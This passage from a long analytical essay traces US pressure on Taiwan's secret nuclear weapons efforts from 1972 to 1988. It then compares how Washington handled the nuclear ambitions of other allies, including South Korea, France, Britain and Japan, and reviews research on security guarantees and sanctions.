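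In February 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing. His approach to China made Taiwan want a bomb more, and it made Washington more determined to prevent one. Taiwan's leaders had to consider how long American protection would last, especially as the United States reduced its forces on the island and, in 1974, removed its nuclear weapons. American officials feared that a Taiwanese bomb would wreck the new relationship with Beijing, or start a war in which the United States would have to decide whether to honour its guarantee. According to Burr, the Nixon and Ford administrations acted to restrain Taiwan because they wanted good relations with Beijing.

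### The Canadian reactor

In 1969, Canada sold Taiwan a 40-megawatt research reactor. It used heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron, so it could run on natural uranium and Taiwan did not need an enrichment plant. According to FAS's *Taiwan*, the reactor began operating in April 1973 and was the same model as the one India used to make material for its 1974 nuclear test.

In November 1972 the CIA estimated that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year. A few months later, State Department scientists thought that a year at full capacity would yield enough for only one test device. The reactor belonged to the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research (INER), which was civilian in name but under military control. An admiral ran the project, and the embassy reported that both Chinese and foreign observers had remarked that the reactor had no research programme.

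Taiwan still had to separate the plutonium. The Nixon administration had vetoed the sale of an American reprocessing facility in 1969, so INER was building a small one, known as the "hot lab", with equipment from several countries. In a March 1973 cable, the State Department reported that Victor Cheng, the secretary general of Taiwan's Atomic Energy Council, estimated the lab would yield only 300 grams of plutonium a year. At that rate, Taiwan would have needed about twenty years to collect enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb, so it had to buy a bigger plant if it wanted a usable arsenal.

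In its estimate, the CIA concluded that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to make and test a nuclear device, but doubted that it would test or stockpile weapons. Open testing might provoke Beijing and would endanger the American support the island depended on. Later evidence supports most of this judgement. Taiwan was hedging, which did not require a test explosion.

### The West German sale, 1972 to 1973

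In November 1972 the scientific counsellor at the West German embassy in Washington told the State Department that Taiwan was discussing a reprocessing plant with Uhde, a German firm. Cheng described the plant as small, but the Americans had heard that it could process fifty tons of fuel a year.

Washington pressed both West Germany and Taiwan to cancel the sale. In Bonn, a senior diplomat told the American ambassador that commercial interests made the sale hard to stop, but that his ministry also opposed it. In Taipei, Ambassador Walter McConaughy warned the foreign minister, Shen Chang-huan, that a marginal local plant could jeopardise Taiwan's nuclear power industry and its wider economy. The Americans also offered to support plans to reprocess Taiwan's fuel abroad. By 7 February 1973 Uhde had withdrawn under pressure from the West German foreign ministry. The next day Shen told McConaughy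 that his government had decided not to buy a plant. Burr leaves open whether the German withdrawal led to that decision.

Taiwan's diplomatic isolation gave the Americans a further argument. Beijing had taken over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and the IAEA was under pressure to cut its remaining contacts with Taiwan. In August 1973, Abraham Friedman of the US Atomic Energy Commission told Cheng that a reprocessing plant would need such intensive and visible inspection that the IAEA might have to break off contact altogether, leaving the plant without safeguards. That, he said, "could prejudice the entire ROC [Republic of China, Taiwan's official name] nuclear power program".

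In October the Americans learned that Taiwan had approached Belgian and French companies about a plant. A team of American officials and scientists visited in November and warned that nuclear cooperation was at risk. Shen assured them that his government had "definitely dropped" the idea. William Gleysteen, the embassy's second-ranking diplomat, would not rule out that someone in Taiwan would try again. He advised Washington to go straight to the premier, Chiang Kai-shek's son Chiang Ching-kuo, if that happened.

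### The pledge of September 1976

According to *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007), American embassies in Europe were reporting signs of new negotiations for a reprocessing plant by the summer of 1976. Rudolph Rometsch, who directed the IAEA's safeguards division, inspected the Canadian reactor and its neighbouring facilities and found reason to suspect secret reprocessing work. He then talked to the *Washington Post*, which reported at the end of August that Taiwan seemed to be reprocessing fuel. Rometsch had said only that this could eventually happen at a pilot plant. Shen denounced the "wild reports", but worded his denial about reprocessing carefully.

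The State Department now believed it had "conclusive evidence" of a secret effort at INER to acquire reprocessing technology. In a demarche, or formal diplomatic protest, it insisted that no reprocessing take place on Taiwan. Burr's summary of the demarche mentions no penalty, but Taiwan could infer one because the United States was the main supplier of the enriched uranium its power reactors needed.

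The government replied on 12 September that it would "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing". Premier Chiang tried to blur the issue, but then gave the American ambassador, Leonard Unger, the same assurance in person. A few days later his cabinet publicly renounced nuclear weapons and reprocessing technology. Washington had told Unger in advance not to express satisfaction with any assurances, because it intended to keep checking.

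When Unger told him this in October, Chiang offered to let American scientists live in Taiwan at his government's expense and work anywhere in the nuclear field. Unger disliked the proposal, partly because it might suggest that the United States was unhappy with the IAEA's inspectors, and preferred periodic visits by American teams. By January 1977, four months after the pledge, the State Department had learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology.

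### The fuel pond, 1977

The next American team arrived that month. When it told INER's leaders that Washington was increasingly restrictive about some kinds of nuclear research, they "sat in deep silence for several minutes". The team was worried about the heavy water work and the hot lab. An inspector, probably from the IAEA, then found an unsafeguarded exit port in the reactor's spent fuel pond. Someone could have removed fuel rods through it without the agency knowing, though nobody had found any missing. Burr's shorter account, *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (2007), says that Taiwanese officials had apparently tried to conceal the port.

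Unger thought the findings confirmed that Taiwan had decided to acquire the ability to make a nuclear explosive. The new Carter administration no longer wanted a pledge about a single plant. On 26 March the State Department told Unger to demand that Taiwan:

- place all its nuclear facilities and materials, present and future, under its cooperation agreement with the United States, which allowed only civilian uses;
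- end all fuel-cycle work that could lead to weapons material, including enrichment and heavy-water production;
- suspend operation of the Canadian reactor;
- send all its plutonium to the United States;
- avoid any activity that, after consultation, Washington judged useful for a nuclear explosive.

The demands went far beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because the last one let the United States decide which research was forbidden. American experts would help carry out the changes, and the State Department drafted the letter in which Chiang was to accept them. Unger had asked what to say if Chiang wanted to see the evidence, but the reply was still unavailable when Burr wrote.

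Chiang accepted the basic demands in April. By May his government had cancelled the Dutch deal, closed the hot lab and shut down the reactor, telling most INER staff that the shutdown was for routine maintenance. Unger called this "an honest, albeit reluctant, effort to comply". He worried about discontent among the nuclear scientists and wanted to strengthen the moderates, notably Cheng, who was in Washington to discuss the licence for Taiwan's first power reactor. Burr's account of the March demands mentions no specific punishment, but the licence gave Chiang's government a good reason to cooperate. After another visit in June, the embassy warned against complacency, because Taiwan's fears for its security would continue to give some people an argument for a bomb.

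Taipei soon asked to restart the reactor. In December the United States set conditions, including safeguards, an acceptable research programme, a plan for the spent fuel and an eventual switch to low-enriched fuel, which carried less risk of proliferation. The reactor restarted in 1978.

### Lasers, 1978

In the summer of 1978 an American team visited the Chungshan Institute. The institute's director, a general named Tang, did not want the visit and did not support his government's promises to avoid nuclear weapons work. The team found that a scientist had been working on enriching uranium with lasers, and could not rule out similar work elsewhere on the island.

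This time the documents include a specific threat. Washington warned that if such suspicions continued, it could no longer support "nuclear export licenses" for Taiwan's power programme, The Diplomat reports. Congress had passed a law that year allowing the executive branch to suspend nuclear exports to countries that broke safeguards or cooperation agreements. It had also passed sanctions laws in 1976 and 1977, which, according to Miller, made such threats more credible.

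In September Unger delivered a letter from Secretary of State Vance to Chiang, who was now president. Unger had never seen Chiang so annoyed. Chiang said that the United States should take his word, and that his country's vulnerability and its "unique relationship" with Washington allowed the Americans to treat it "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". Within a week he answered Vance that Taiwan was doing no research on enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production, and had "no intention whatsoever to develop nuclear weapons". He also renewed his offer to host American scientists, which Unger now thought useful.

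American officials disagreed about how to interpret this activity. A State Department briefing from about that time found no evidence of a weapons programme but said some of INER's projects needed close scrutiny. The embassy concluded the same year that Taiwan was keeping its weapons "option open", according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2019. Both assessments could be correct if the government was hedging.

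### Leverage after the treaty

On 15 December 1978 Carter announced that the United States would recognise the government in Beijing and end its defence treaty with Taiwan. The treaty required a year's notice, so it lapsed at the start of 1980. Taiwanese officials saw that this might affect their nuclear promises. At a defence symposium, one senior official argued that Taiwan needed nuclear weapons and that "we need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others opposed him strongly, and the government did not repudiate its promises.

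The United States no longer had a treaty to withdraw, but in the exchanges that Burr describes, its officials had rarely threatened to end the treaty. They had talked about reactors, fuel and export licences, all of which Taiwan still needed. In the earlier model's terms, the ally's belief in the patron, q, had fallen sharply, while the economic penalty, e, was as large as before. A week after Carter's announcement, officials in Washington were already working on a new nuclear agreement. It was to include a confidential assurance that Taiwan considered itself bound by the NPT and by its secret understandings with the United States from 1976 to 1978.

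Taiwan's isolation also made it hard to avoid American controls by turning to another supplier. In 1980 West German firms wanted to join its reactor projects, and Bonn had to ask Washington how to safeguard their exports. The only workable route was an existing agreement between the United States, Taiwan and the IAEA. American officials replied that they would have to approve any additions, and that the promises Taiwan had made to the United States would also apply to German equipment. A country with normal diplomatic relations could have made its own arrangements with Bonn and the IAEA.

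American arms mattered at least as much. Taiwan faced an army it could not match, and no other large supplier was willing to anger Beijing for long. In August 1982 President Reagan signed a communiqué with China on American arms sales to the island. Global Taiwan Institute's *Reagan’s Memo and its Prequel on Arms Sales to Taiwan* describes the secret memorandum in which he told his officials how to interpret the communiqué, and an earlier note of his about keeping "our promises to Taiwan". Arms sales were a form of protection that Washington could adjust each year, so they were easier to use as leverage than a treaty, which it could only keep or end.

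Taiwan seems to have complied for a while. In May 1979 an American team found INER's staff "highly cooperative" and apparently saw no research that raised doubts.

### The last attempt, 1985 to 1988

The fullest account of the 1980s is a 2018 book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker, summarised in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. They write that in 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun, the head of Taiwan's armed forces, ordered INER to reach the point where it could produce nuclear weapons within three to six months. The military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack for no longer than that.

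Taiwan was too small and crowded to test a bomb, so its scientists relied on computer simulations and high-explosive experiments, which were much easier to hide than a reactor. They planned a small weapon that an attack aircraft could carry in a modified fuel tank. The Americans had stopped Taiwan from building ballistic missiles that could deliver a warhead to China, but had inadvertently helped it develop the aircraft. INER was also building a fairly large secret plant to separate plutonium. According to the same study, the 1977 agreement had forced Taiwan to halt its weapons work temporarily, but its ambiguities allowed the work to resume.

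Colonel Chang Hsien-yi had led the development of the simulation codes and became INER's deputy director. In Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*, he recalls declining a lunch invitation from a caller from "a company" while he was training in the United States around 1970. He agreed to talk to the CIA in 1980 and became a regular informant in 1984. *Defector reveals mini-nuke project against China*, a Taipei Times report on his memoir, dates the first contact to 1982. Every two or three months Chang met an American officer near a night market in Taipei to confirm intelligence, describe new projects and pass on photographs of documents.

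In 1987 President Chiang was dying and Taiwan was moving from martial law towards elections. Albright and Stricker write that the Reagan administration feared Hau might seize power and order the production of weapons, and decided to end the programme first. Farley adds that the United States also had reason to hurry because Chang's information was so specific that Taiwanese investigators could probably have traced it to him. The BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis* reports that Chang's wife and children left for a holiday in Japan on 8 January 1988, and that he flew to the United States the next day on a false passport supplied by the CIA. President Chiang died that week.

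American officials then visited INER and found a hot-cell facility, a set of shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium there, but the facility violated the earlier understandings. Washington demanded that Taiwan dismantle it and shut down the Canadian reactor. It also required the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to sign another renunciation of nuclear weapons research. Taiwan agreed within about a month of Chang's departure. It filled the secret separation plant with concrete, which took fifty trucks and most of the island's daily concrete output. The Americans took back the heavy water and, over the next few years, removed most of the reactor's spent fuel.

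Estimates of how close Taiwan came to a bomb vary widely. The BBC's report puts it a year or two away. Hau, who was promoting his diaries at the time, went much further, telling reporters that Taiwan had long been able to make nuclear weapons (Taipei Times, 2000). Without plutonium, Taiwan had at most a design and some of the means to build it.

### Coercion or intelligence?

Taiwan can look like a clear success for coercion. It gave ground in every confrontation, even while the United States was openly leaving the alliance. The Institute for Science and International Security emphasises that Taiwan gave up the programme although it had not settled its conflict with China and did not fully trust the United States to save it. Keeping the programme would have left Taiwan with fewer arms and without reactor fuel or the support of its closest friend. Burr points out that Washington also opposed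 the Indian and Pakistani programmes but lacked the power to change their direction.

China also helped to restrain Taiwan. Beijing had warned that it would respond with force if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, and Chang says he believed it. American and Chinese officials shared some information about the programme. A Taiwanese leader who defied Washington therefore risked a Chinese attack just when he had driven away his main arms supplier. South Korea's leaders had also faced a hostile neighbour, but they still had American troops.

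Coercion mostly produced promises that did not last. American officials discovered the violations through disclosures and inspections. The West German embassy disclosed the Uhde deal, inspectors found the exit port and the laser work, and Chang reported on INER from the inside. Albright and Stricker say that Chang was not a spy in the 1970s, so at least one other person probably was. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed* presents an earlier article in which Albright and Corey Gay traced how the American controls imposed in the 1970s proved essential when Taiwan tried again a decade later.

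Chang's own contribution is harder to judge. He says that the Americans already had the evidence and needed him to corroborate it. Albright gives him more credit, arguing that after years in which Taiwan's cover stories had held up well, Chang supplied proof it could not deny. Both claims can be true, because Taiwan had denied everything since 1973 and could dismiss a satellite photograph more easily than the word of its own deputy director. But most of what is publicly known about the 1980s comes from Chang and from a book sympathetic to him, and American documents on those years are sparse. *Review Essay* (Ordeman, 2023) gave that book two stars out of five.

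American leverage and intelligence also depended on each other. Taiwan admitted American inspectors because it was in no position to refuse them, which was Chiang's complaint in 1978. Few allies would have let foreign officials tour a military laboratory and question its director. The inspectors' findings would have had little effect if Washington had had nothing to withhold.

Pressure and spying do not fully explain why the 1988 settlement held when the 1977 one did not. In 1977 the Americans had leverage and good information, and the reactor was already shut down, but they let it restart on conditions that Taiwan had not fully met years later. The switch to low-enriched fuel was only a proposal in July 1980, and an entry in the National Archives' *ISCAP Decisions Table 2014* shows that the State Department was still writing about removing the spent fuel in February 1987. For most of that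 decade, Taiwan was accumulating plutonium in its spent fuel and needed only a hidden plant to extract it.

In 1988 Washington insisted on removing the equipment and material. Taiwan's new president was less tied to the generals' plans, which probably made agreement easier. But any later leader who wanted a bomb would have had to start again without the reactor, the heavy water or most of the fuel. Albright and Stricker think Taiwan could still rebuild its nuclear infrastructure and train new staff, but would need several years.

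## What comparison across allies shows

South Korea and Taiwan both sought a bomb while the United States was promising to defend them, and many other American allies at least considered one. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered nuclear weapons since 1945, more than half of them aligned with the United States. By the 1970s, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered a bomb, while only one of the Soviet Union's seven Warsaw Pact allies ever did. Gerzhoy, whose figures Miller quotes, found that twelve of twenty-seven American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War. If protection makes a bomb unnecessary, these countries should have been among the least interested in one.

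Part of the puzzle comes from counting loose partners as allies. Lanoszka lists years of nuclear weapons activity for twenty-four countries besides the two superpowers. Thirteen of them were American partners at some point, but he classes only six as treaty allies: Argentina, Australia, Britain, France, South Korea and Taiwan. The other seven, including Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, had no treaty committing the United States to defend them, so their interest in a bomb is weak evidence about whether guarantees work.

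The Warsaw Pact is also a poor basis for comparison. HCSS (2020), a Dutch think tank, notes in a review of Lanoszka's book that the pact's members had a less than voluntary relationship with the Soviet Union. Moscow did not have to persuade them that it would stay, whereas America's allies relied on a country an ocean away and had good reason to wonder whether it would.

### Guarantees go to countries that already want a bomb

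Patrons promise to defend countries at risk of attack, and those countries have the strongest reasons to want nuclear weapons. A simple count of allies with nuclear ambitions can therefore make a useful guarantee look useless or even harmful.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 states face a dangerous enemy. Of those 40, 60 per cent would consider building a bomb without a guarantee and 30 per cent would consider it with one. Of the 60 safe states, 5 per cent would consider it. A patron guarantees 30 of the threatened states and none of the safe ones. Nine of the 30 allies (30 per cent) then consider a bomb. Nine of the 70 states without a guarantee (13 per cent) also consider one, six of them threatened and three safe. The guarantee has halved the share of allies that would consider a bomb, yet allies are still more than twice as likely as other states to consider one.

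Researchers can correct for this by comparing states that face similar threats, if they can measure those threats. Correcting for guarantees that respond to nuclear ambitions is harder. In *Securing guarantees*, a University of Texas thesis, Phillips argues that most research takes threats and guarantees as given, although proliferation can change both and can lead great powers to strengthen their commitments. If patrons give more protection to allies that show interest in the bomb, protection and interest will appear together even where protection reduces interest.

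The opposite bias can make guarantees look more effective than they are, by crediting them with restraint that came before them. In 1954 West Germany had to renounce making nuclear weapons on its own territory before the Western powers would admit it to NATO. A patron that demands such a pledge at the start will end up with allies that were more willing than most to give one.

### What the statistics can settle

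For *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, Singh and Way (2004) built a data set that divides the path to a bomb into three stages: exploring the option, pursuing a programme and acquiring a weapon. This improved on recording only who has the bomb, since so few states have ever built one. They used hazard models to estimate how a state's circumstances change its chance of reaching a stage in a given year.

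The clearest statistical support for guarantees comes from Bleek and Lorber's *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), which combines an analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that guarantees "significantly reduce" recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of research on nuclear policy and proliferation, count this among the results that support what policymakers already believed. In statistics, though, a "significant" effect is one that chance alone would be unlikely to produce, and it can still be small.

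Lanoszka cites a study which found that an alliance with a major power makes a state less likely to acquire or even consider nuclear weapons. A second study found that nuclear-armed protectors have little effect on whether a state has a nuclear weapons programme, but discourage existing programmes from going further. That is nearly the opposite of Lanoszka's own view that alliances are better at preventing programmes than at stopping them.

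The best-known article on stationed troops, Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), has been cited for conflicting findings. Lanoszka cites it for the finding that troop deployments can strengthen alliance commitments and curb proliferation, while HCSS cites it for the conclusion that an American conventional presence does not shape proliferation among allies. Given this disagreement, the article cannot settle the matter, and the argument for troops has to rest mainly on the history of individual countries.

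Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, studied whether stationing nuclear weapons on an ally's soil prevents armed conflict. They found that the alliance with a nuclear power does more to prevent it than the weapons do. The study covered attacks on allies, not the allies' own nuclear ambitions, but its finding gives allies a sensible reason to care less about American warheads than about other signs of commitment.

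Bell (2016) reassessed the whole literature in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* and found that most of the variables scholars use do not strongly explain which states seek the bomb. Even fewer improve predictions. According to Lanoszka, a test of this kind found alliances only weakly correlated with different measures of proliferation. Solingen, in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies?*, welcomed Bell's article and stressed that most models fail to predict cases outside the sample used to build them. A model can fit a few dozen past decisions by chance, and there are few new decisions to test it on.

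The data have problems too. A 2012 revision of Singh and Way's list dates South Korea's weapons activity from 1959 to 1978, although Park Chung-hee started his programme in the early 1970s. Lanoszka reprints the list with a warning that some dates are debatable. A model using the 1959 date would place South Korea's interest in a bomb a decade before Nixon withdrew any troops, and would miss the connection between the withdrawal and the programme. Lanoszka also complains that such data sets can include Indonesia because of its leaders' statements while leaving out West Germany, Japan and Italy, which were acquiring enrichment or reprocessing plants.

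Guarantees are no easier to measure. South Korea had the same defence treaty in 1968, when its president was not yet seeking a bomb, and in 1975, when he was. A variable that records only whether a state has a treaty cannot explain the change. The statistics suggest that guarantees probably reduce nuclear ambitions on average, but they cannot show whether an ally held back because it felt safe or because it feared losing its reactor fuel.

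### Sanctions that dependent states see coming

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. Miller attributes the fall to American sanctions policy. Congress passed the Symington Amendment in June 1976, and it took effect in August 1977. It banned American economic and military aid to countries that did not comply with international rules and inspections on enrichment technology.

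Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that since Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, sanctions have deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have failed to halt programmes already under way. A government that depends heavily on the United States anticipates the damage sanctions would do and never starts a programme. The governments that go ahead are mostly those with little to lose, so sanctions usually fail when Washington imposes them. A tally of sanctions cases would therefore show a poor record even if the threat was working very well.

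South Korea and Taiwan fit this account reasonably well. They started their programmes before the laws existed, when they had less reason to expect severe punishment, and made concessions once Washington used its leverage. It would count against the theory if highly dependent states had kept starting programmes after 1977 while clearly understanding the penalties.

Lanoszka thinks that Taiwan did that. According to Miller, Taiwanese officials were unsure how far Washington would go until the Symington Amendment took effect, and they stopped once they knew. But within a year the Americans found secret work on uranium enrichment, and a decade later they learned of a hidden reprocessing programme. Lanoszka credits American intelligence with the eventual success, because Washington could not impose sanctions over work it had not detected.

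The discovery of 1978 does not refute Miller's theory. The Americans found the laser work that summer, but it may have begun before the law took effect, and the evidence concerned one scientist's research. The revival of the 1980s is a more serious problem for the theory. When General Hau ordered preparations for a bomb in 1985, the American laws were well known and Taiwan still depended on American arms and reactor fuel. The best defence of Miller is that Taiwan aimed to stay a few months short of a weapon and gave in within weeks of exposure. In that case, the threat of sanctions limited how far Taiwan went, which is a weaker claim than that it deterred Taiwan from starting.

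Lanoszka also doubts that other governments learned much from American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan, because Washington applied it quietly to avoid alarming China and Japan. This objection weakens the idea that those two confrontations gave the United States a reputation for toughness, but it matters less for the argument about the laws, which were public.

It is harder to know whether American sanctions caused the worldwide fall in new programmes. In *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller argues that they did, using case studies of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France. Julia Macdonald, reviewing the book in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), found the argument about sanctions convincing but pointed out that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear materials and equipment, emerged in the same years. A government that abandoned its plans in 1978 might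 have feared American sanctions, or might have found nobody willing to sell it a plant. According to the Brown University profile, dependence on the United States correlates closely with not having a programme, as Miller would expect. But dependent countries often bought their reactors from America and its friends, so export controls would affect many of them too.

### Power, threat and the French bomb

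Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, look at the ally's enemies as well as its patron. They argue that a state gets a bomb only if it has both the willingness and the opportunity. It is willing if it faces a grave threat that no reliable ally covers, and it has the opportunity if it is strong enough relative to its adversaries to deter them from attacking before the weapon is ready.

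This explains why Taiwan could want a bomb badly and still have little chance of building one. American protection was becoming less reliable, but China was much stronger than Taiwan and had warned that it would use force. France had a better opportunity and became the clearest case of an American ally that built a bomb and kept full control of it.

The French government set up its first bodies aimed at producing nuclear weapons at the end of 1954. According to Lanoszka, French leaders had noticed that Eisenhower's threats of massive retaliation led to no nuclear response to communist advances in Indochina. Washington's hard line against France and Britain in the Suez crisis of 1956 also left a deep impression on them. In 1959 Charles de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether his successors would risk the devastation of American cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free. France tested a 70-kiloton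 weapon in the Algerian desert in February 1960.

The United States had little to threaten France with. The French economy grew about twice as fast as Britain's between 1950 and 1973, and by 1965 France was converting its surplus into gold and putting pressure on the dollar. Andrew Coe recalls in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues that the Kennedy administration tried and failed to persuade France to give up its weapons. In 1966 de Gaulle took France out of NATO's military command. By the end of the decade the United States was seeking French cooperation on nuclear weapons.

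Monteiro and Debs find that two kinds of state decide the bomb is essential to their security, very powerful ones and weak ones without ironclad guarantees. A weak state that still wanted the bomb despite an excellent guarantee would be evidence against their theory. West Germany, which Miller offers as a counterexample, nearly fits that description.

One possible answer is that the guarantee was less than ironclad, but the theory would be impossible to refute if the only evidence of a weak guarantee were the ally's interest in a bomb. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (2014) tries to avoid this problem by using histories of each country to identify the states it regarded as direct threats, then using the behaviour of nuclear powers to judge which side each would take in a conflict. This measure does not depend on the ally's nuclear plans. However, it emphasises what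 the patron did, whereas Adenauer's loss of confidence in 1956 began with a newspaper report of troop cuts that did not happen.

### Britain, Japan and the pressure Washington did not apply

Francis Gavin makes the largest claim for American policy. In Lanoszka's summary, Gavin holds that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been as central to American grand strategy as containing the Soviet Union or keeping the world economy open. If so, we would expect Washington to have opposed its friends' nuclear weapons as well as its enemies', even when this somewhat hindered its other aims. The claim would look doubtful if Washington had repeatedly left strong leverage over an ally's nuclear programme unused.

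According to Coe's review in Saunders and colleagues, Miller's book describes how, in the 1950s, American officials seriously considered letting certain allies have nuclear weapons. Miller argues that the United States came to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to any country, including allies, because China's test in 1964 and India's in 1974 made officials fear that one new nuclear state would lead to several more. Coe dates the change to 1961, when the Kennedy administration moved to discourage allied programmes and tighten control over American warheads in Europe.

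Coe has a different explanation for the change, based on joint work with Jane Vaynman. If the United States allowed its allies to have the bomb, the Soviet Union would allow its own allies to have it. Neither superpower would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over their allies, so they did better by cooperating to stop everyone. On this account, the United States was firm with its allies partly so that the Soviet Union would be firm with its own, and a history of non-proliferation that covers only American policy is incomplete.

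Britain is the most awkward case for Gavin's argument. The British would have preferred to build a bomb with the Americans, but the McMahon Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets. The British government decided to build one in 1947 and tested it in 1952. The British wanted the bomb because it could deter another attack like the one in 1940, and because they thought a great power had to have one.

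Unlike France, Britain was vulnerable to economic pressure. It devalued the pound in 1949 and 1967, and during the Suez crisis Eisenhower restrained it by threatening the currency. Britain also fell behind in the technology for delivering its warheads. It accepted sixty American Thor missiles whose warheads stayed in American custody, then relied on Skybolt, an American air-launched missile that the Kennedy administration proposed to cancel. At Nassau the two governments agreed that Britain would buy Polaris submarine missiles instead.

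The American diplomat George Ball urged President Johnson to use this weakness. He argued that Britain could not spare the money and foreign exchange for its nuclear submarines, and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, also thought Britain would benefit from cancelling Polaris. Johnson declined. According to the historian David James Gill, whom Lanoszka quotes, Johnson wanted Britain to keep its military commitments around the world and share some of the burden of the Cold War. By the early 1970s Britain had four submarines with sixteen Polaris missiles each. It still buys its missiles from the United States but controls whether to fire them.

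Britain already had a bomb by then, and persuading it to disarm would have been much harder than stopping a project that existed only on paper. Japan is a fairer comparison with South Korea. China's 1964 test led Japanese leaders to examine the American guarantee more closely. As an American withdrawal from Vietnam became likely, they began to invest seriously in nuclear technology and made uranium centrifuges a national priority. Japan relied on American support for its civilian nuclear programme, which Washington could withhold.

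The United States made little use of its security guarantee as leverage over Japan. Lanoszka finds that American officials gave Japan assurances when it asked for them but mostly did not force it to make non-proliferation commitments. The Ford administration held back for diplomatic and possibly economic reasons, while its diplomats were telling South Korea to cancel a smaller plant. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976, mainly because of domestic politics and a safeguards agreement it found acceptable. It kept its enrichment and reprocessing plants, and soon afterwards Japan and Washington were in a dispute over one of them.

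The comparison supports a weaker version of Gavin's claim. From the 1960s the United States consistently preferred that its allies not have nuclear weapons, but how hard it pressed them depended on what else it wanted from them. Its wish for better relations with China made it press Taiwan harder.

### Troops at the start, dependence at the end

Lanoszka explains separately why allies begin nuclear work and why they stop. An ally becomes interested when it fears losing the conventional forces that make its guarantee believable. Once the ally has started, its dependence on the patron for money and technology is the patron's best tool, though domestic politics may matter more than either. He expects preventing nuclear work to be easier than reversing it.

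Australia's programme began much as he would predict. Between 1956 and 1963 the government tried to buy tactical nuclear weapons from Britain, and when this failed it turned to developing its own. Australia had a security treaty with the United States and New Zealand, but the United States did not station forces in Australia under it. In January 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its troops from Southeast Asia. The prime minister, John Gorton, signed the NPT but insisted that it did not bind Australia until ratification. Meanwhile his government planned a 500-megawatt power reactor and made a secret nuclear cooperation agreement with France.

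The programme ended because members of Gorton's own Liberal Party removed him from office. The Labor Party then won power. It favoured disarmament and wanted to spend money on universal health care and free university education, and it ratified the treaty in 1973. The United States was leaving Vietnam and improving relations with China at the time, so Australia had more reason to fear abandonment than before, though some of its leaders worried more about the United States dragging them into a war. Lanoszka finds no sign that American coercion caused the decision.

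Norway is harder to fit into a theory that relies so heavily on troops. It bordered the Soviet Union, refused to host American bases and announced in 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on its soil. Its military leaders considered a Norwegian bomb only briefly. Lanoszka points to the difficult terrain, which protected Norway from a conventional invasion, and to the governing party's wish for agreement at home and calm relations with Moscow. These reasons are plausible, but unless the theory specifies in advance which allies can feel safe without foreign troops, any ally that has none and still doesn't seek nuclear weapons can be explained away as an exception.

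HCSS raises the broader objection that most allies had several sufficient reasons to stay non-nuclear, so it is difficult to tell which one mattered. Lanoszka's summary of his main cases, West Germany, Japan and South Korea, has the same problem. He judges that fears about the alliance help to explain why all three became interested in nuclear weapons, but he rates prestige equally as an explanation in each case. He finds little or no support for the alliance explanation of why West Germany and Japan stopped, and an unclear result for South Korea. HCSS also notes that he devotes only about a page to the Soviet Union and China as patrons. His theory may describe the problems of one distant superpower more than those of alliances in general.

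Etel Solingen would give more of the credit to domestic economic strategy. As Lanoszka describes her argument, Park gave up the bomb because suspicion about it would have threatened the export-led growth on which his political survival depended. Lanoszka replies that her evidence is weak. Solingen quotes Park on ending activities that waste resources, but Park did not say he meant the weapons programme. His behaviour after his wife's murder in 1974 also does not suggest a leader preoccupied with regional stability, since he mobilised large protests against Japan, where the assassin had lived.

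The two accounts are closer than this exchange suggests. South Korea's growth needed electricity, and in 1975 its plans for nuclear power depended on American and Canadian reactors. Solingen explains why a leader like Park would care about losing those reactors, and Lanoszka explains why the United States could threaten him with that loss. To choose between the two accounts, one would need the case of a ruler who depended just as heavily on American technology but did not base his power on economic growth.

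### The cases side by side

West Germany is the most useful of the main cases for separating the effects of dependence on protection from those of dependence on technology, because it relied on the United States for protection but much less for technology. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as the United States wanted, but kept the right to enrich and reprocess. South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for both protection and technology, and had to give up plants as well as make promises. France built a bomb without needing American help.

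This pattern supports Lanoszka's view that a patron's strongest leverage over an ally's nuclear work comes from the ally's economic and technological dependence, but it does not prove it, because other factors also varied. Washington discovered the South Korean programme early and had other suppliers' support, so dependence alone may not explain the result. Britain and Japan also show that a dependent ally can keep its weapons or its plants if the patron decides not to press it to give them up.

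| | West Germany | South Korea | Taiwan | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the United States | High for defence, low for money and nuclear technology | High for defence, reactors, fuel and credit | High for arms, reactors and fuel, even after the treaty ended | Considerable after 1945, low by the 1960s |
| Stage when Washington found out | A joint project with France and Italy; no national programme | Early; it was still buying a reprocessing plant | Early in 1966; much further along by 1988, but without a bomb | Well advanced; no longer secret by 1958 |
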